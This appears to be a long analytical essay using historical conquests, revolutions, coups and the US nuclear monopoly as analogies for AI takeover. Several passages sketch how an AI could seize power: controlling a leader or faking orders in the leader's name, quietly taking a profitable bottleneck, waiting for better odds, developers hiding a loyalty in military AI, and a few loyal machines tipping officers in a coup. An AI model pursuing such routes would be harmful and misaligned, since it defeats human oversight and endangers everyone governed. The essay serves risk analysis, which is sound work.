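Manco soon found that he had little power. The Pizarro brothers humiliated him and imprisoned him when he tried to escape. In April 1536 he got out of Cuzco by promising to come back with gold, and by early May his army had surrounded the city. Estimates of the army's size run from 40,000 to 200,000. The defenders were 190 Spaniards and several thousand indigenous auxiliaries.

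The attackers set the thatched roofs on fire with heated sling stones and quickly took most of the city. The defenders saved themselves by storming Sacsayhuamán, the fortress above the city, following a plan that one of Manco's relatives had devised. Meanwhile, Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui destroyed the relief columns that Francisco Pizarro sent from Lima. Kokotajlo's summary lists four columns, while ICT, a Native American news outlet, lists five. Nearly 500 Spaniards died in them, about three times as many as had fought at Cajamarca. Quizo then attacked Lima and died there. According to ICT, he had overreached.

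Manco gave up the siege after ten months, when morale was falling and Almagro was on his way back from Chile with several hundred men. Almagro had gone there to look for another rich empire. If he had found one, he might not have returned in time to help.

Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of forested mountains north-west of Cuzco. *Voices from Vilcabamba* (Bauer, Halac-Higashimori and Cantarutti, 2016) describes how he broke the bridge behind him and escaped two Spanish expeditions, in 1537 and 1539. The second searched for more than two months without learning where he was. In 1538 he surrounded and defeated a Spanish force that had advanced too quickly. He raided the road between Cuzco and Lima so often that the Spaniards built a new town to protect it.

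The conquerors were also killing one another. Almagro died in 1538 in a war with the Pizarros, his supporters murdered Francisco Pizarro in 1541, and Gonzalo Pizarro later rebelled against the king and killed the viceroy. Manco sheltered some fugitives from these wars, and in about 1544 they stabbed him to death during a game, hoping the Spanish authorities would reward them.

Manco Inca's state survived him. His son Sayri Tupac left Vilcabamba in 1557 in exchange for a rich estate, but the agreement did not bind another son, Titu Cusi, so the Spaniards had to negotiate again after Sayri Tupac died. Titu Cusi accepted Spanish sovereignty in a treaty of 1566 but stayed in Vilcabamba. A new viceroy invaded in 1572 and executed the last ruler, Tupac Amaru. *Vilcabamba and the Archaeology of Inca Resistance* (Bauer, Fonseca Santa Cruz and Aráoz Silva, 2015) treats the years from 1536 to 1572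 as a single war.

The best candidate for the point of no return in Peru is 1537, when the siege of Cuzco ended and the Spaniards had reinforcements. It cannot have been the capture of Atahualpa, because four years later the Incas could still surround Cuzco with an army that outnumbered its Spanish garrison by hundreds to one. By the time Vilcabamba fell in 1572, it had long ceased to threaten Spanish control of the rest of Peru. In Kokotajlo's AI examples, the decisive moment comes before anyone sees a defeat, whereas the Incas lost their ruler and their capital several years before they lost their realistic chance of driving the Spaniards out.

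Even the date 1537 applies only to the conquest that Pizarro began. If Manco had taken Cuzco and Lima, other Spaniards would probably have returned to a country they now knew was full of gold and silver. But they would have met a better-prepared enemy, since the Incas captured swords, guns and horses during the war, and by the 1560s many could shoot and ride well. Pizarro's victory was therefore highly contingent, and some kind of Spanish domination was less so, although nobody can say how long a victory by Manco could have delayed it.

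### Albuquerque's ports

Portuguese ships first reached India by sailing around Africa in 1498. The trade they found there was much richer than anything in Portugal, a kingdom of a little over a million people. Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's forces in the region from 1509, wanted to control the trade by holding the places it had to pass through. Malacca commanded the strait leading to China and the Spice Islands, Hormuz the entrance to the Persian Gulf, and Aden the approach to the Red Sea. Goa, on India's west coast, would serve as a base.

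Kokotajlo notes that Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, more than Cortés or Pizarro had at first, and more support from home than they did. His opponents also used gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. They had also lived with Old World diseases for centuries. If this account is accurate, neither an epidemic nor a large technological gap can explain his conquests.

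Albuquerque first attacked Hormuz in 1507 with about 500 men. He beat its fleet, made its king pay tribute and began to build a fort, but several of his captains deserted and he had to leave in 1508. He came back in 1515 with about 1,500 Portuguese and several hundred Indian soldiers. A minister controlled the young king at the time. Albuquerque had the minister killed, finished the fort and left the king on his throne as a vassal.

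Albuquerque took Goa in early 1510 after Timoji, a local privateer captain, told him it was poorly defended. The city belonged to the sultanate of Bijapur, whose army drove him out within about three months. The monsoon then trapped his ships in the river. He recaptured Goa in November with about 1,500 Portuguese, while Bijapur's main army was away. Ships newly arrived from Portugal, including a squadron the king had intended for Malacca, made the second attack possible.

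Albuquerque led the attack on Malacca in July 1511 with a little over a thousand men. They won a foothold, withdrew, and took the city in August after a second assault. Some of the city's foreign merchants had quarrelled with the sultan and helped the Portuguese, and Chinese traders lent them vessels. The sultan escaped, and his heirs kept attacking Malacca from nearby territory for decades.

Albuquerque attacked Aden in March 1513, but the scaling ladders broke under the weight of the soldiers and the attack failed. He sailed on into the Red Sea, where he achieved little.

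Kokotajlo's claim that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513 is wrong. By the end of that year Albuquerque held Goa and Malacca, but he did not secure Hormuz until 1515, a few months before he died, and he never took Aden. The Red Sea route stayed open, and by mid-century it again carried large quantities of spices to Egypt and Venice. In his talk, Kokotajlo also credited the campaign with several naval victories over the Ottoman Empire, but Albuquerque's predecessor won the major victory of those years, off Diu in 1509, against a fleet sent by Egypt's Mamluk rulers.

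Albuquerque's conquests were still remarkable. With a few thousand men over several years, he took three of the most valuable ports in Asia. Portugal kept Hormuz for more than a century, Malacca for 130 years and Goa until 1961. Kokotajlo is right that there was no civil war as large as the Incas', but divisions in the palace helped Albuquerque at Hormuz, and discontented merchants helped him at Malacca.

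The political scientist J. C. Sharman explains such successes very differently from Diamond. His book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) challenges the theory that Europe expanded because of a "military revolution", the combination of drilled infantry, gunpowder fortresses and large permanent armies that developed there from the sixteenth century. Sharman objects that Europeans seldom fought this way overseas. They arrived in small numbers, often as private adventurers or trading company employees, and had no general military superiority over the major powers of Asia and Africa before the late eighteenth century.

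In Sharman's account, Europeans survived in Asia largely by deferring to powerful rulers and finding local partners. They also wanted control of sea routes and a few harbours, which the great Asian empires could tolerate because their own wealth and prestige came mainly from land. The Mughals, Ottomans and Manchus made much larger conquests in the same period. Sharman thinks Europe's early expansion looks unstoppable mainly because we know what happened in the nineteenth century.

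Sharman's argument supports Kokotajlo on an important point, since it implies that small forces could win valuable positions without much better weapons. But it also suggests that these forces kept their positions partly because stronger powers did not think them worth a full-scale war. Bijapur lost a port but survived as a state until the Mughals conquered it in 1686. An AI system might likewise gain control of a profitable bottleneck without alarming governments enough to unite them against it. That would give the AI income and a base, but it would not be a takeover while governments could still remove the AI.

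### The expeditions that found no empire

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked his cases. He replied that three such conquerors from one small region in one short period could hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. Before he found Albuquerque, he had also predicted that there would be a third case. But anyone who searches for spectacular conquests is likely to find one. To test the claim, he would have had to list the attempts first and then count the successes.

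When an audience member asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Cartwright, in *Conquistador* (2022), gives a gloomier picture in which few of these adventurers made their fortunes and many expeditions brought back little wealth. Some of the best-known failures and stalled conquests are these:

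| Expedition | Result |
|---|---|
| Narváez in Florida, 1528 | About 300 men marched inland; four members of the expedition reached Mexico in 1536 |
| Almagro in Chile, 1535–37 | Found no rich empire and returned to Peru |
| De Soto in the North American south-east, 1539–43 | De Soto died in 1542; about half of some 600 men reached Mexico |
| Coronado in the North American south-west, 1540–42 | Found no golden cities and went home |
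| Montejo and his family in Yucatán, 1527–46 | Failed twice before founding a lasting colony; the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697 |
| Valdivia and his successors in southern Chile, from 1550 | The Mapuche killed Valdivia in 1553 and stayed independent until the nineteenth century |
| Portuguese fleets on the coast of China, 1521–22 | Ming fleets defeated them twice; the Portuguese settled at Macau in the 1550s with Chinese permission |

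If we add Cortés and Pizarro to the six Spanish ventures in the table, two out of eight quickly brought down an empire. But the proportion depends on what one counts. Both expeditions in the Americas that seriously attacked a large empire succeeded. Only one of the first three Spanish expeditions to Mexico did, and Pizarro reached Cajamarca on his third voyage down the Pacific coast. A list of famous failures also leaves out parties that vanished and left little record.

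Even two successes out of two would be weak evidence of a high success rate, since two independent attempts with even odds would both succeed a quarter of the time. The two conquests also were not independent. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done and used a similar plan, while the Incas apparently knew nothing about it, so the conquests are closer to one successful method used twice than to two separate trials.

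Two such conquests in fifteen years show that Mexico was not a freak event under the conditions of the time, which included a divided empire, a ruler the attackers could reach, and a supply of reinforcements. But we cannot estimate an AI system's probability of success from these cases, because nobody knows how often it would meet similar conditions or how many attempts there would be.

They also show why the ratio of the attacker's strength to the victim's can mislead. Kokotajlo wrote in the discussion of his talk that, going by their equipment, he would have expected the conquistadors to defeat a force about ten times their size, yet they overcame empires about 10,000 times bigger. A reader suggested, and Kokotajlo agreed, that conquest spreads more like an epidemic. Once an attacker is strong enough for each victory to help with the next, the size of the conquest depends mainly on how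 much there is to conquer. On this view, Pizarro's ratio reflects the size of the Inca empire more than his abilities, and Narváez could not have matched it in Florida however well he fought.

### Why empires could fall faster than chiefdoms

Hernando de Soto, who led the horsemen who visited Atahualpa's camp, later used the same method in North America, seizing chiefs to obtain food and porters. Each hostage was useful only within one chief's territory, so de Soto had to seize another chief when he crossed the border. In October 1540 a captive chief named Tascalusa led him into an ambush at the town of Mabila, where the Spaniards won but lost much of their equipment.

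The career of Martín García Óñez de Loyola shows a similar contrast. He led the men who captured Tupac Amaru in 1572, which ended the Inca state. In 1598, when he was governor of Chile, Mapuche fighters surprised his camp and killed him, and the Spaniards then lost their towns south of the Biobío river. The Mapuche had war leaders but no permanent ruler whose surrender would have bound all their communities.

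Unlike these societies, an empire already collected tribute, organised labour and trained people to follow orders from the centre, so a conqueror who captured the centre could use the whole system. An empire also had many subjects who resented it and might welcome an ally. Scattered communities had to be persuaded or defeated one by one. Political organisation was not the only difference. The south-east of North America had little gold to attract reinforcements, and southern Chile was very far from Spain.

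Niccolò Machiavelli argued in *The Prince*, written in about 1513, that a state in which everyone served a single lord, like the Ottoman Empire, would be hard to conquer but easy to hold once the ruling family was gone. A kingdom of independent barons, like France, would be easier to enter, because some baron would always let the invader in, but harder to hold. The Inca empire was unusually exposed because its civil war gave Pizarro a way in, as a baron might have, and it still had a central authority for him to capture.

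Centralisation was therefore dangerous when a state was also divided and its ruler was easy to reach. Ming China was highly centralised, but its government was united enough to send fleets against the Portuguese, and no foreign captain could get near the emperor with an armed party. Manco could besiege Cuzco with such a large army only because people still answered a call from the Inca. In Vilcabamba he avoided ambushes by Spanish negotiators and kept moving, and after guests killed him, regents ruled for his young son.

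A government or company would have a comparable weakness to AI takeover if its staff carried out any order that appeared to come from the top. An AI system that controlled the leader, or could convincingly issue orders in the leader's name, might direct far more people and equipment than it had of its own. It would gain much less if officials had already agreed whose orders to follow when their leader was no longer acting freely, and could recognise when that had happened.

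## How regimes collapse in days: East Germany in 1989 and the Soviet coup of 1991

When two sides claim power, soldiers and officials usually watch one another before choosing, because backing the loser may end their careers or their lives. Their caution can produce a momentum shift, in which people suddenly change their minds about who will win and therefore about whom to support. Cortés's allies went home when he seemed beaten and returned when he survived. In a modern state, such a shift can bring down a government within days while its army and police are still intact, so a forecaster who compares only the two sides' resources will miss it.

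### One person in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how small a difference can decide whether such a shift starts. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone. The risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so a more cautious person might wait for 80 others.

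In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by somebody with threshold 2, the window still breaks, but the riot ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals for the first event and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens for the second, although 99 of the 100 people were the same.

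The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing at the first level where F(r) = r. A small change in people's thresholds usually moves that level only slightly. Occasionally it removes the stopping point altogether, and the riot grows until it reaches the next one. Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If he spread the thresholds more widely without changing the average, the number of rioters crept up to about six. When the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100.

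Crowds from the same city can produce both outcomes. Suppose each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common among the city's residents, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculated a 37 per cent chance that a crowd contains nobody willing to start, and a further 14 per cent chance that it contains one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 per cent. About half of all crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, and many of the others would produce far more.

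Near-identical societies can thus have opposite outcomes, but only if they are close to a tipping point. When Granovetter's team simulated the effect of friendships, the crowd that had produced a riot of 100 usually produced a single rioter, and the crowd that had produced one rioter rarely produced more than five or ten. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a government could survive almost any single accident or is one accident away from collapse, because nobody can see people's thresholds.

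### Hidden opposition in East Germany

*Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran, explains why people's thresholds stay hidden. It was published in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall opened. In Kuran's model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing the rewards and punishments against the discomfort of misrepresenting what they think. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because one person's choice barely changes it. As the opposition seems to grow, joining it becomes safer, so people who dislike the government only mildly begin to join too.

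Kuran called the concealment "preference falsification". It can make a government that most people privately hate look unshakeable, even to its enemies. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, sixteen months before he fled. As late as December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), which applied his theory to Eastern Europe, reported a survey taken in early 1990 in which about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. After a revolution, people reveal complaints they had kept to themselves, and historians can use them to support almost any explanation. Kuran thinks this is why revolutions that surprised everybody later seem inevitable. The grievances that came to light after 1989 therefore do not prove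 that East German communism was bound to fall that year. Its fall may still have been inevitable despite the surprise, since a government can be doomed without anyone knowing it.

The protests grew out of weekly prayers for peace at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig. About 1,200 people gathered there on 4 September 1989, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, and the secret police tore down their banners. For the following weeks, the history site *WE are the People!*, a UC Santa Barbara chronology and other accounts give different figures, but they agree on the pattern:

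| Monday in 1989 | Estimated crowd in Leipzig |
|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 |
| 25 September | 5,000 to 8,000 |
| 2 October | 10,000 to 25,000 |
| 9 October | 50,000 to 70,000 |
| 16 October | 100,000 to 120,000 |
| 23 October | 300,000 to 320,000 |

Tens of thousands of East Germans had left through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia that summer. According to the museum Runde Ecke Leipzig, in *October 2, 1989*, the exodus prompted more of those who stayed to protest openly. It also showed them how many others were unhappy. One demonstrator, Katharina Steinhäuser, told the Goethe-Institut, in *Autumn '89*, that when she heard about the thousands marching in Leipzig, she felt she could no longer stand aside. She was describing a threshold, the number of protesters at which a person becomes willing to join them.

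Scholars disagree about what people learned from the size of the crowds. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991. She argues that they revealed how bad the regime was, and that they faded once they had little left to reveal. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp replied that her model made unrealistic assumptions and that she had no data on what protesters believed. Surveys from 1990 suggest that protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If so, their overconfidence helped the movement, because it increased turnout and so made success more likely. But the surveys relied on memories collected after the victory, which are doubtful evidence of earlier beliefs, as Kuran's argument implies.

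### The night of 9 October

On 9 October, the protest could easily have ended in a massacre. Chinese troops had killed demonstrators in Beijing in June, and the East German leadership had praised them for it. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the police in Leipzig had live ammunition. That afternoon, the conductor Kurt Masur and several others, including local party officials, wrote an appeal for calm that promised dialogue. Leipzig radio broadcast it and clergy read it out in churches. When the march began, the police withdrew to the side streets.

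Supporters of Egon Krenz, the Politburo member in charge of security, later said he had prevented an attack. But Masur contended, and communist officials confirmed, that Krenz's instruction to let the march proceed came only after it had started. The decision not to shoot therefore seems to have depended on a few people in Leipzig who had no clear orders. No single organisation could have called off the crowd either. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, which draws on a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents, finds that no group organised that night's gathering.

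The lack of bloodshed is probably the most contingent feature of the revolution. If the police had fired, most people's thresholds for joining the marches would have risen sharply, at least for a while. The shooting might have ended the marches, as it did in Beijing, or it might have split the party and the army. The marchers could not know which, and according to the journal *APuZ* (2019), the usual success story hardly conveys this uncertainty.

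But Soviet policy limited the government's options. Soviet tanks had crushed an East German uprising in 1953. In 1989, according to *A Different October Revolution* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2009), the government had to choose between the Chinese model and its Soviet patron's advice not to use force. If it had carried out a massacre, it would have faced the consequences alone.

### A press conference and an open gate

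Erich Honecker, who had led the party since 1971, resigned on 18 October, and Krenz replaced him. In early November, the new leadership drafted a rule that would let citizens apply for permission to travel and receive it quickly. The rule was to take effect on 10 November, to give offices time to prepare.

On the evening of 9 November, the party's spokesman, Günter Schabowski, who had missed the discussion of the new travel rule, read it aloud at a televised press conference. A reporter asked when it would take effect. Schabowski looked through his papers and answered that, as far as he knew, it took effect immediately. West German television, which most East Germans could receive, reported that the border was open. Thousands of people walked to the crossings in Berlin, where the guards had no new instructions. The officer in charge at Bornholmer Strasse, Harald Jäger, opened the gate against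 orders, and the other crossings soon followed.

If Schabowski had known the intended date, people would have queued at government offices the next morning. East Germany would still have had freer travel within days, because its leaders had already conceded it. But they might have kept some control over the process and used it to bargain with West Germany for money. When and how the Wall opened depended on Schabowski's mistake and another man's response to it.

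The weakness behind these events was much older. By 1989, according to the historian Patrick Major's *Behind the Berlin Wall*, East Germany owed 49 billion marks in Western currency, and servicing the debt took 60 per cent of its annual export earnings. Honecker had ignored the planners' warnings. The Bundesbank later estimated the net debt at much less, but in 1989 Honecker's successors worked from the planners' estimate. They could not easily buy off the protesters with consumer goods or pay for years of isolation.

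The historian Stephen Kotkin called East Germany "a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run". A review essay in The New York Review of Books objects that he leaves too little room for the people who opposed the regime. The comparison with a bank run is still useful, because a run can ruin a sound bank as well as an insolvent one, while a Ponzi scheme is bound to collapse sooner or later. East Germany was somewhere in between, since its debts made reform or bankruptcy likely but did not make it inevitable that hundreds of thousands of people would march.

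The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (2010), makes this middle position more precise. In his model, the same society can settle into either of two sets of expectations. Structural conditions affect how many people mobilise under one set, but under the other a revolution is certain not to happen. A poor economy may therefore explain why a protest grew large without explaining why people came to think protest was possible.

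Communist governments also fell in Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania, which suggests that the cause was not unique to Leipzig. These cases were not independent, though, because people in each country watched what happened in the others, and all these governments were affected by Moscow's decision on whether to intervene. Kuran thinks that if events had moved more slowly, Soviet conservatives might have had time to oust Mikhail Gorbachev and send in the army. Communist rule in East Germany would therefore probably have ended even if local events had gone differently, as long as Gorbachev stayed in power and refused to intervene, but its end was much less certain under another Soviet leader.

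### Coups as coordination games

Soviet conservatives tried to remove Gorbachev in August 1991. A coup involves far fewer people than a revolution, but the people involved face a similar choice. Kuran's model gives more weight to a lieutenant stationed in the capital than to a peasant in a remote region. In a coup, officers who command troops near the capital carry nearly all the weight.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups and on data about 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which everyone wants to make the same choice as the others. The historian Danny Orbach, in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), contrasts this with two older views of coups, as battles that the stronger or more skilful side usually wins and as elections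 in which officers vote for the side they prefer. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said instead that they had chosen the side more likely to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers, and almost none wanted a civil war.

This is why plotters try to seize the radio station. Singh argues that they should use the broadcast to announce that they have already won and that everyone important has joined them, rather than to explain why their cause is just. Even if the announcement is false, officers who think their colleagues believe it will go along with the coup, which makes it true.

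Singh divides coups into those led by senior commanders, by middle-ranking officers and by ordinary soldiers. Higher-ranking plotters succeed more often. Generals can summon other commanders to a meeting, present the coup as settled and give orders through the normal chain of command. A captain has to convince strangers in public, and mutinous privates have to do so without any authority.

The figures on rank do not show how well any given plot would do. The economist Francesco Capozza points out in *When Coups Win* that plotters choose when to act. They move once their chances justify the risk of punishment, so the success rate mainly reflects how much risk they will accept. This could explain why the rate has stayed near one-half while attempts have become much rarer. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts about a dozen attempts a year in the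 1970s and four or five a year since 2010. An AI system that could wait for better odds, or that did not fear punishment, might have a very different success rate.

Orbach accepts Singh's central idea but thinks he takes it too far. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and the data omit everything before 1950. In July 1944, German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Nobody believed them once it was clear that Hitler had survived their bomb. In February 1936, rebels held central Tokyo and some undecided generals were leaning towards them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Shared beliefs about who had the right to command determined which claims of victory people accepted. In Turkey in 2016, plotters made the recommended broadcast, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's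 phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

### Three days in August

By the summer of 1991, Gorbachev had agreed to a treaty that would transfer much of the Soviet government's power to its republics. The signing was due on 20 August. On 18 August, plotters in his government cut the telephone lines to his holiday house in Crimea, then sent a delegation to demand a state of emergency. He refused. The plotters' committee included the vice-president, the prime minister, the ministers of defence and the interior, and the head of the KGB, the security service. By Singh's evidence, plotters this senior had unusually good prospects.

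On the morning of 19 August, state television announced that Gorbachev was ill and that the committee had taken charge. Tanks entered Moscow. KGB commandos were already near the country house of Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, but they received no order to arrest him. He drove to the Russian parliament, climbed onto a tank and called for a general strike. That evening, the vice-president's hands trembled at the committee's press conference, and state television's news programme showed Yeltsin on the tank.

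On 20 August, tens of thousands of people surrounded the parliament. Some tank crews had already gone over to Yeltsin. The committee planned to storm the building that night, but commanders of the units assigned to lead the assault hesitated or refused, and it never began. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. On 21 August, the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow. Gorbachev returned that night, and the authorities began arresting the plotters.

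In Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, the committee had much more power than Yeltsin's side throughout. Yeltsin's supporters spread the story, much of it untrue, that the plotters were decrepit old men and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters came to believe that their troops would not obey, and they called off the attack. They controlled television and needed to use it to show that everyone had already accepted them, but they had used it to talk about Gorbachev's health and the country's troubles. They also left Yeltsin free, which gave doubtful officers someone else to obey.

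The crowd probably mattered in this coup, although Singh thinks civilians rarely do. The crowd could not have stopped the commandos, but its presence meant they could not take the building without killing many people. That gave commanders a strong reason to wait and see what others would do.

The coup's failure was highly contingent. A single order on the first morning would have removed Yeltsin, and the officers who later wavered would have had no obvious alternative to the committee. The breakup of the Soviet Union was less contingent. Lithuania had declared independence in 1990, several other republics wanted to leave, and the plotters had no solution to the economic crisis. They might have kept the union together by force for some years. Instead, their failure discredited the central government, and the union dissolved within four months.

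### Where a snowball stops

Momentum is also central to Kokotajlo's account of takeover as a diplomatic process, in which each victory brings allies who help with the next. August 1991 shows that momentum can reverse, since officers who follow the coup committee because they expect it to win will leave when they no longer expect that.

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, a reader asked why no empire had ever covered the whole world if each conquest made the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that distance and language make a large empire harder to run, and that its people lose cohesion as their enemies become weaker and more remote. Another participant estimated that large premodern empires rarely grew beyond about 60 million people. The Mongols reached perhaps 110 million and split within a generation. A newcomer can also find allies who already have a quarrel with the local power, as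 the Tlaxcalans did, at the start of a war, whether or not it has conquered anyone else.

These limits matter less inside a single state, where officers share a chain of command and watch the same broadcasts, and one government can fall in three days. An AI that wanted to control the whole world this way would have to repeat the process in other countries, whose governments would have seen what happened to the first one. It could move faster if it was already working inside many of them.

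A snowballing collapse of this kind also needs people who can change sides. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize power without relying on such people. In the past, anyone who seized power depended on soldiers and officials, and enough of them could stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. If AI systems did their work and obeyed only the small group, that check would disappear. A president might openly order military AI to be loyal to the president alone, or a developer might hide a loyalty to itself in systems that the army later buys. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, likewise expect that automating key state functions could eventually reduce the human support needed to seize power.

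If the border post and the assault force had been automated, there would have been no Harald Jäger to open the gate and no commanders to hesitate outside the Russian parliament. Rumours and visible nerves would matter much less. The outcome would depend more on which side had the stronger machines, and on decisions made long before the coup, such as who trained the systems, who could inspect them and whose orders they accepted. The point of no return might come when an army installs a system with a hidden loyalty, years before anyone notices a coup. Single events would still matter, but the decisive one might be an inspection that finds the hidden loyalty in time or misses it.

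Copies of one AI system could also change sides more abruptly than people do. Human soldiers differ in how many others must defect before they will, so a few defect first and give their commanders some warning. If a hundred copies of a system would each defect once thirty human soldiers had done so, the thirtieth defection would cause all hundred to defect together. A stolen password or a flaw in training could likewise turn an entire force at once. Automation could therefore make a coup depend less on individual soldiers and more on a single technical failure.

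Most armies and ministries will rely on both people and AI for some time, and a small automated force could then have a large effect on what the people do. In Granovetter's second crowd, one person riots and the other 99 stand still. Add one machine that riots regardless of what anyone else does, and there are two rioters. The two people with threshold 2 then join, followed by those with thresholds 3 and 4, and soon everyone has joined. A plotter with a few unconditionally loyal machines might not need to automate the whole army, because seeing the machines join could convince human officers that the plot was going to win.

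## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States had an enormous lead after 1945 but did not turn it into domination, whereas Cortés and Pizarro began with very little and ended up ruling empires. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union's test on 29 August 1949. It also had the world's largest economy and a homeland that no enemy could seriously attack. Yet in those four years communist governments tightened their hold on eastern Europe, and communist armies won most of China.

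Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in this period, or at least been in a position to get one. Whether he is right depends on how many bombs the United States had, whether it could deliver them, and what they would have done to the Soviet Union.

### A very small stockpile

The number of bombs was so secret that few senior officials knew it. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), Truman looked "grim and gray" when he learned the true figure in 1947. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official totals:

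| Year | Bombs | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 |

Some reference works give higher numbers. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, lists 32 bombs for 1947 and 110 for 1948. Both figures are far below the 400 or so bombs that the United States needed to defeat the Soviet Union, according to *American Diplomacy*. The entire official stockpile of 1949 had less explosive power than one hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954.

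Most of the early bombs were stored as unassembled parts. A team of 39 people needed two days to put one together, and when tension over Berlin rose in the spring of 1948, the only trained team was in the Pacific for weapons tests. The United States probably could not have assembled 20 bombs in a month. At the start of that year, the Air Force had six fully qualified crews and 32 working bombers that could carry an atomic bomb. About a fifth of the target cities were too far away for the crews to fly home.

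In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning. None of them could carry an atomic bomb. The first unit able to carry one arrived in July 1949, after the blockade had ended.

Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force, in October 1948. He soon ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from high altitude. LeMay claimed that not one aircraft completed the mission as planned (Meilinger 2014, *How LeMay Transformed Strategic Air Command*). The command's official history gives a less severe account but records an average miss of two miles, far enough that most targets would have survived a bomb of that period.

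The bombers improved quickly, and by January 1949 more than 120 could carry atomic weapons. The monopoly was therefore most useful in its last few months.

### What an attack would have done

American planners believed the Soviet Union could mobilise 245 divisions, send 120 of them into western Europe and overrun most of it in 45 days. The United States had one division there. Later researchers, notably the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, argued that many of the Soviet divisions were badly under strength. But American leaders acted on the estimates they had, and their early war plans gave up most of mainland Europe at the start of a war.

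The American plan of January 1949 was for bombers to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities in about a month. The defence secretary, James Forrestal, doubted that this would win a war and asked for a study. That May, Harmon, Rice and colleagues reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, that if every bomb reached its target, up to 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be casualties. The Soviet Union would temporarily lose 30 to 40 per cent of its industrial capacity. Its government would not surrender, and most of its people would become more willing to fight. Its armies could still advance rapidly into western Europe, though they would weaken later, mainly for lack of fuel.

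These estimates are believable partly because an Air Force general chaired the committee, and the Air Force had the most to gain from optimistic ones. They also fit recent experience, since the Soviet Union had just lost about 27 million people and much of its industry in the war with Germany and had kept fighting. The assumption that every bomb would reach its target was generous, given the results at Dayton. Yet Harmon and colleagues called the advantages of using the bomb early "transcending", because nothing else could do such serious damage so fast.

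By Bostrom's standard of complete world domination, the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage before August 1949. It could probably have destroyed many Soviet cities and won a long war, but western Europe might have been occupied for much of that war. It might have gained a decisive advantage by keeping its economy on a war footing and building bombs as fast as possible, but voters wanted the opposite. The army had 8.3 million people in 1945, including its air forces. Two years later it had under a million, excluding the air forces.

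American superiority probably peaked after the monopoly ended. In 1953 the United States had 1,169 bombs, while its intelligence services expected the Soviet Union to have at most 200 by the middle of 1954 and few means of delivering them to American cities. That lead did not last. Norris (2013) argues in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance and that the United States could never take advantage of its superiority.

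### The case for threatening or striking first

Some prominent people wanted to use the lead while it lasted. From 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international control of atomic energy. He expected Stalin to give in. Russell later denied having called for such a threat, then admitted it in a 1959 interview.

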